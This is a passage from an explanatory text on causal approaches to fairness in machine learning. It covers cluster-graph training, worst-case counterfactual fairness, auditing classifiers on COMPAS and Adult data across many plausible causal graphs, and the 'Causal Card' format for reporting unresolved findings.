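2. Grouping the variables creates no cycles. An analyst who put address at birth and current address in one cluster would break this rule if the first affected schooling and schooling affected the second.
3. Every independence between clusters follows from the cluster graph, which is the faithfulness assumption applied to clusters.

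Clusters complicate the rules for colliders. Suppose race affects income and age affects health, and the analyst puts income and health in one cluster. Arrows from both race and age point into the cluster, as they would into a collider, but if income and health are unrelated, conditioning on both does not link race to age. The learning algorithm therefore records, for each cluster between two others, whether conditioning on it connects them, separates them or does neither.

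Chikahara's training procedure then has four steps.

1. List every set of clusters that could be the direct causes of X, excluding sets that would create a cycle or a collider that the data rule out.
2. Add further clusters to a set if it doesn't block every back-door path. If the graph doesn't show which clusters to add, split the troublesome ones into single variables and learn the graph again.
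3. For each set, reweight the training records so that the groups have the same mix of the variables in that set, then measure how far apart the groups' predictions are. The measure compares whole distributions and not only averages.
4. Train the model to minimise its prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the largest of these distances.

If the developer treats some variables as allowed, the comparison also holds those variables fixed, as in interventional fairness.

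Requiring fairness in the worst case can be demanding. Suppose that, in the neighbourhood example, a model scores defendants by adding points for group and points for neighbourhood. If neighbourhood is a confounder, group has no effect on the score only when the model gives no points for group. If neighbourhood is a mediator, group also affects the score through neighbourhood, so a model that gives no points for group must give none for neighbourhood either. The only model that is fair under both graphs therefore gives everyone the same score, unless the developer allows the path through neighbourhood.

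Chikahara tested the method on simulated data with up to 45 variables in clusters of three. With 45 variables and linear relationships, its unfairness averaged 0.020, compared with 0.081 for a model trained without a fairness constraint. Two earlier methods that learn graphs of single variables scored 0.040 and 0.052. The one that scored 0.040 comes from *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* and assumes that no plain line touches X. The scores varied so much across the 20 datasets that the differences between the three methods are uncertain.

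When Chikahara gave each method the correct partially directed graph, the three scores fell to 0.013, 0.018 and 0.010, and the cluster method was no longer clearly better than the others. Its advantage therefore seems to come mainly from making fewer mistakes in learning the graph. The method lost some of this advantage when the grouping broke the rule against cycles. With 15 variables, it was no fairer than a model that left out X.

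On the Adult data, the cluster method had an unfairness of 0.014, compared with 0.030 for the unconstrained model. It ranked a random high earner above a random low earner 83% of the time, while the unconstrained model did so 87% of the time. Nobody knows the true graph for these data, so Chikahara scored all the models on a graph from an earlier paper, and the scores may be wrong if that graph is wrong.

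Su and colleagues extended worst-case reasoning to counterfactual fairness. If X may affect any of three variables describing a person, there are eight possible combinations of variables it does affect. Their method calculates the unfairness under each combination, then adjusts a trained model's decisions to keep the worst case within a chosen limit. In a simulated example with four subgroups, the calculated range contained the true unfairness for every subgroup. But three of the four ranges also contained zero, so they didn't establish whether the model was unfair to those subgroups, or in which direction.

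The "worst case" in these methods is the worst only among graphs without hidden common causes. In the neighbourhood example, if an unrecorded variable affects both group and rating, neither adjustment set is valid, and the true total effect could lie outside the range of 5 to 11 points.

### Repeating the audit over many graphs

An auditor who wants to check an existing model can repeat the same audit under many graphs and see how often the verdict changes. Chris Russell, Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced a related idea in *When Worlds Collide* (2017), where they trained models to be approximately counterfactually fair under several hand-drawn causal models at once. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, generate the graphs from data instead. The auditor supplies only restrictions, such as "race comes before criminal record". The procedure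 is as follows:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the training records, with replacement, so that some records appear several times and others not at all. Repeat this, for example, 100 times.
2. Run a discovery algorithm on each sample under the restrictions, and list every graph in the resulting equivalence class.
3. Fit a set of equations to each graph.
4. Use each set of equations to work out what every person in a separate test set would have been like as a member of the other group, and give the result to the model under audit.
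5. Record the share of decisions that switch under each graph, then report the average and the range that covers 95% of the graphs.

Valério and colleagues first tried this on simulated data with a protected attribute X and two other variables, W₁ and W₂. They audited a logistic regression classifier that used only W₁ and W₂. The table gives the share of negative decisions that became positive when X changed from 0 to 1.

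| Restriction on the graphs | Number of graphs | Average share that switched | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 327 | 0.205 | 0 to 0.600 |
| X comes before W₁ and W₂ | 109 | 0.579 | 0.500 to 0.667 |
| X does not affect W₁ | 209 | 0.004 | 0 to 0.067 |

Requiring X to come first excluded two-thirds of the graphs. In most of the excluded graphs, X was an effect of W₁ or W₂ and affected nothing, so changing it switched no decisions. The average of 0.205 therefore combines graphs with a share near 0.58 and graphs with a share of zero, and hardly any graph has a share close to it. The average also depends on how many graphs each sample contributes. A sample that leaves all three variables linked without directions contributes six graphs, while one that leaves them in an undirected chain contributes three, although neither is better evidence.

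The restriction in the last row was false, since X did affect W₁ in the simulation, yet it produced the narrowest of the three ranges. Valério and colleagues also measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the graphs disagree about the arrows among X and its effects. This disagreement was 0.37 when X had to come first and 0.26 under the false restriction. An auditor who relied on either the width of the range or the disagreement score would have been most confident in the wrong answer.

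The researchers used the COMPAS data to train classifiers to predict reoffending without using race. They required race, age and sex to come before the criminal record and the current charge in the causal graph, and allowed no links among race, age and sex. Under these restrictions, an average of 26.5% of the white defendants whom a logistic regression predicted would not reoffend would have received the opposite prediction if they had been Black, with a range of 24.5% to 29.1%. For another type of classifier, the average, minimum and maximum were all 28.8%.

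If the restrictions hold and no important variable is hidden, these results are strong evidence that the classifiers violate counterfactual fairness. Race was not an input, so it influenced the predictions only through other variables, such as prior offences, whose use a court might allow. Adding the restrictions narrowed the range of verdicts, even though the graphs then differed slightly more on what race affects. Graphs can therefore differ in ways that hardly matter to the verdict.

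For the Adult data, the unrestricted audit pointed to no discrimination, but with high uncertainty. When the researchers required sex, race, age and native country to come before the other variables, the audit found with high confidence that the classifiers were counterfactually unfair to women. This reversal is a good reason to impose an order of events, since the unrestricted audit included graphs in which a person's job or marriage affected their sex.

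The ranges allow for uncertainty about arrows among recorded variables and for some chance variation in the sample. They don't allow for hidden variables or for the COMPAS records covering only people the police arrested. Drawing more samples would not widen the ranges to reflect these gaps, because every sample comes from the same records.

### Reporting the disagreement

If plausible graphs still lead to different verdicts, an auditor can report the disagreement instead of choosing one graph. Zanna and colleagues propose a standard document for this, the Causal Card, which is meant to keep a finding's qualifications attached to it as it passes from analysts to managers, lawyers or regulators.

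A card has six fields. For the neighbourhood example, an auditor might fill them in like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and claim | Officials rate defendants as high-risk or not; the claim is that group membership raises the rate for group 1. |
| Graphs considered | Neighbourhood as a confounder, and neighbourhood as a mediator. |
| Assumptions and omissions | No hidden common cause of neighbourhood and rating; no data on earlier police stops or unemployment. |
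| Stability | The direct effect is 5 points under both graphs; the total effect is 5 or 11 points. |
| Status of the claim | Stable for the direct effect; sensitive to assumptions for the size of the total effect. |
| Response | Review now how officials use group membership; collect addresses at birth before deciding what to do about neighbourhood. |

The status applies to a particular claim, not to a whole graph, so one card can contain both a firm finding and an open question. The third possible status is "unresolved", which Zanna and colleagues regard as a legitimate audit result. Their example is a card for the Adult data, where three discovery algorithms disagreed. They classify the claim that a protected attribute affects income as "assumption-sensitive / unresolved" and advise against asserting or denying a discriminatory path based on any one algorithm.

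An institution can act before a finding is resolved. Zanna and colleagues argue that the response should also depend on how serious and reversible the harm would be. If a rating can keep someone in jail, a court might reasonably suspend its use while the question is open. They also warn that failing to find unfairness under one graph doesn't prove that a system is fair.

Of these approaches, only the card includes hidden variables in the report, but it names them without showing how much they matter. A sensitivity analysis can estimate that. In the neighbourhood example, suppose unemployment raises the chance of a high-risk rating by 25 percentage points. To explain the whole direct effect, unemployment would have to be 20 percentage points more common in group 1 than in group 0 among people in the same type of neighbourhood. Someone with local employment figures could judge whether that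 is likely.

Zanna and colleagues give no general rule for deciding which graphs are plausible enough to include, which leaves room for abuse. They note that institutions may play down uncertainty when they want approval for a system and emphasise it when they want to postpone a remedy. A company could turn a stable finding into an unresolved one by adding a graph in which income affects sex. But the card asks for the reasons behind the choice of graphs, so an outside reader could challenge such an addition. Zanna and colleagues have not yet tested how auditors and decision-makers would use the cards.
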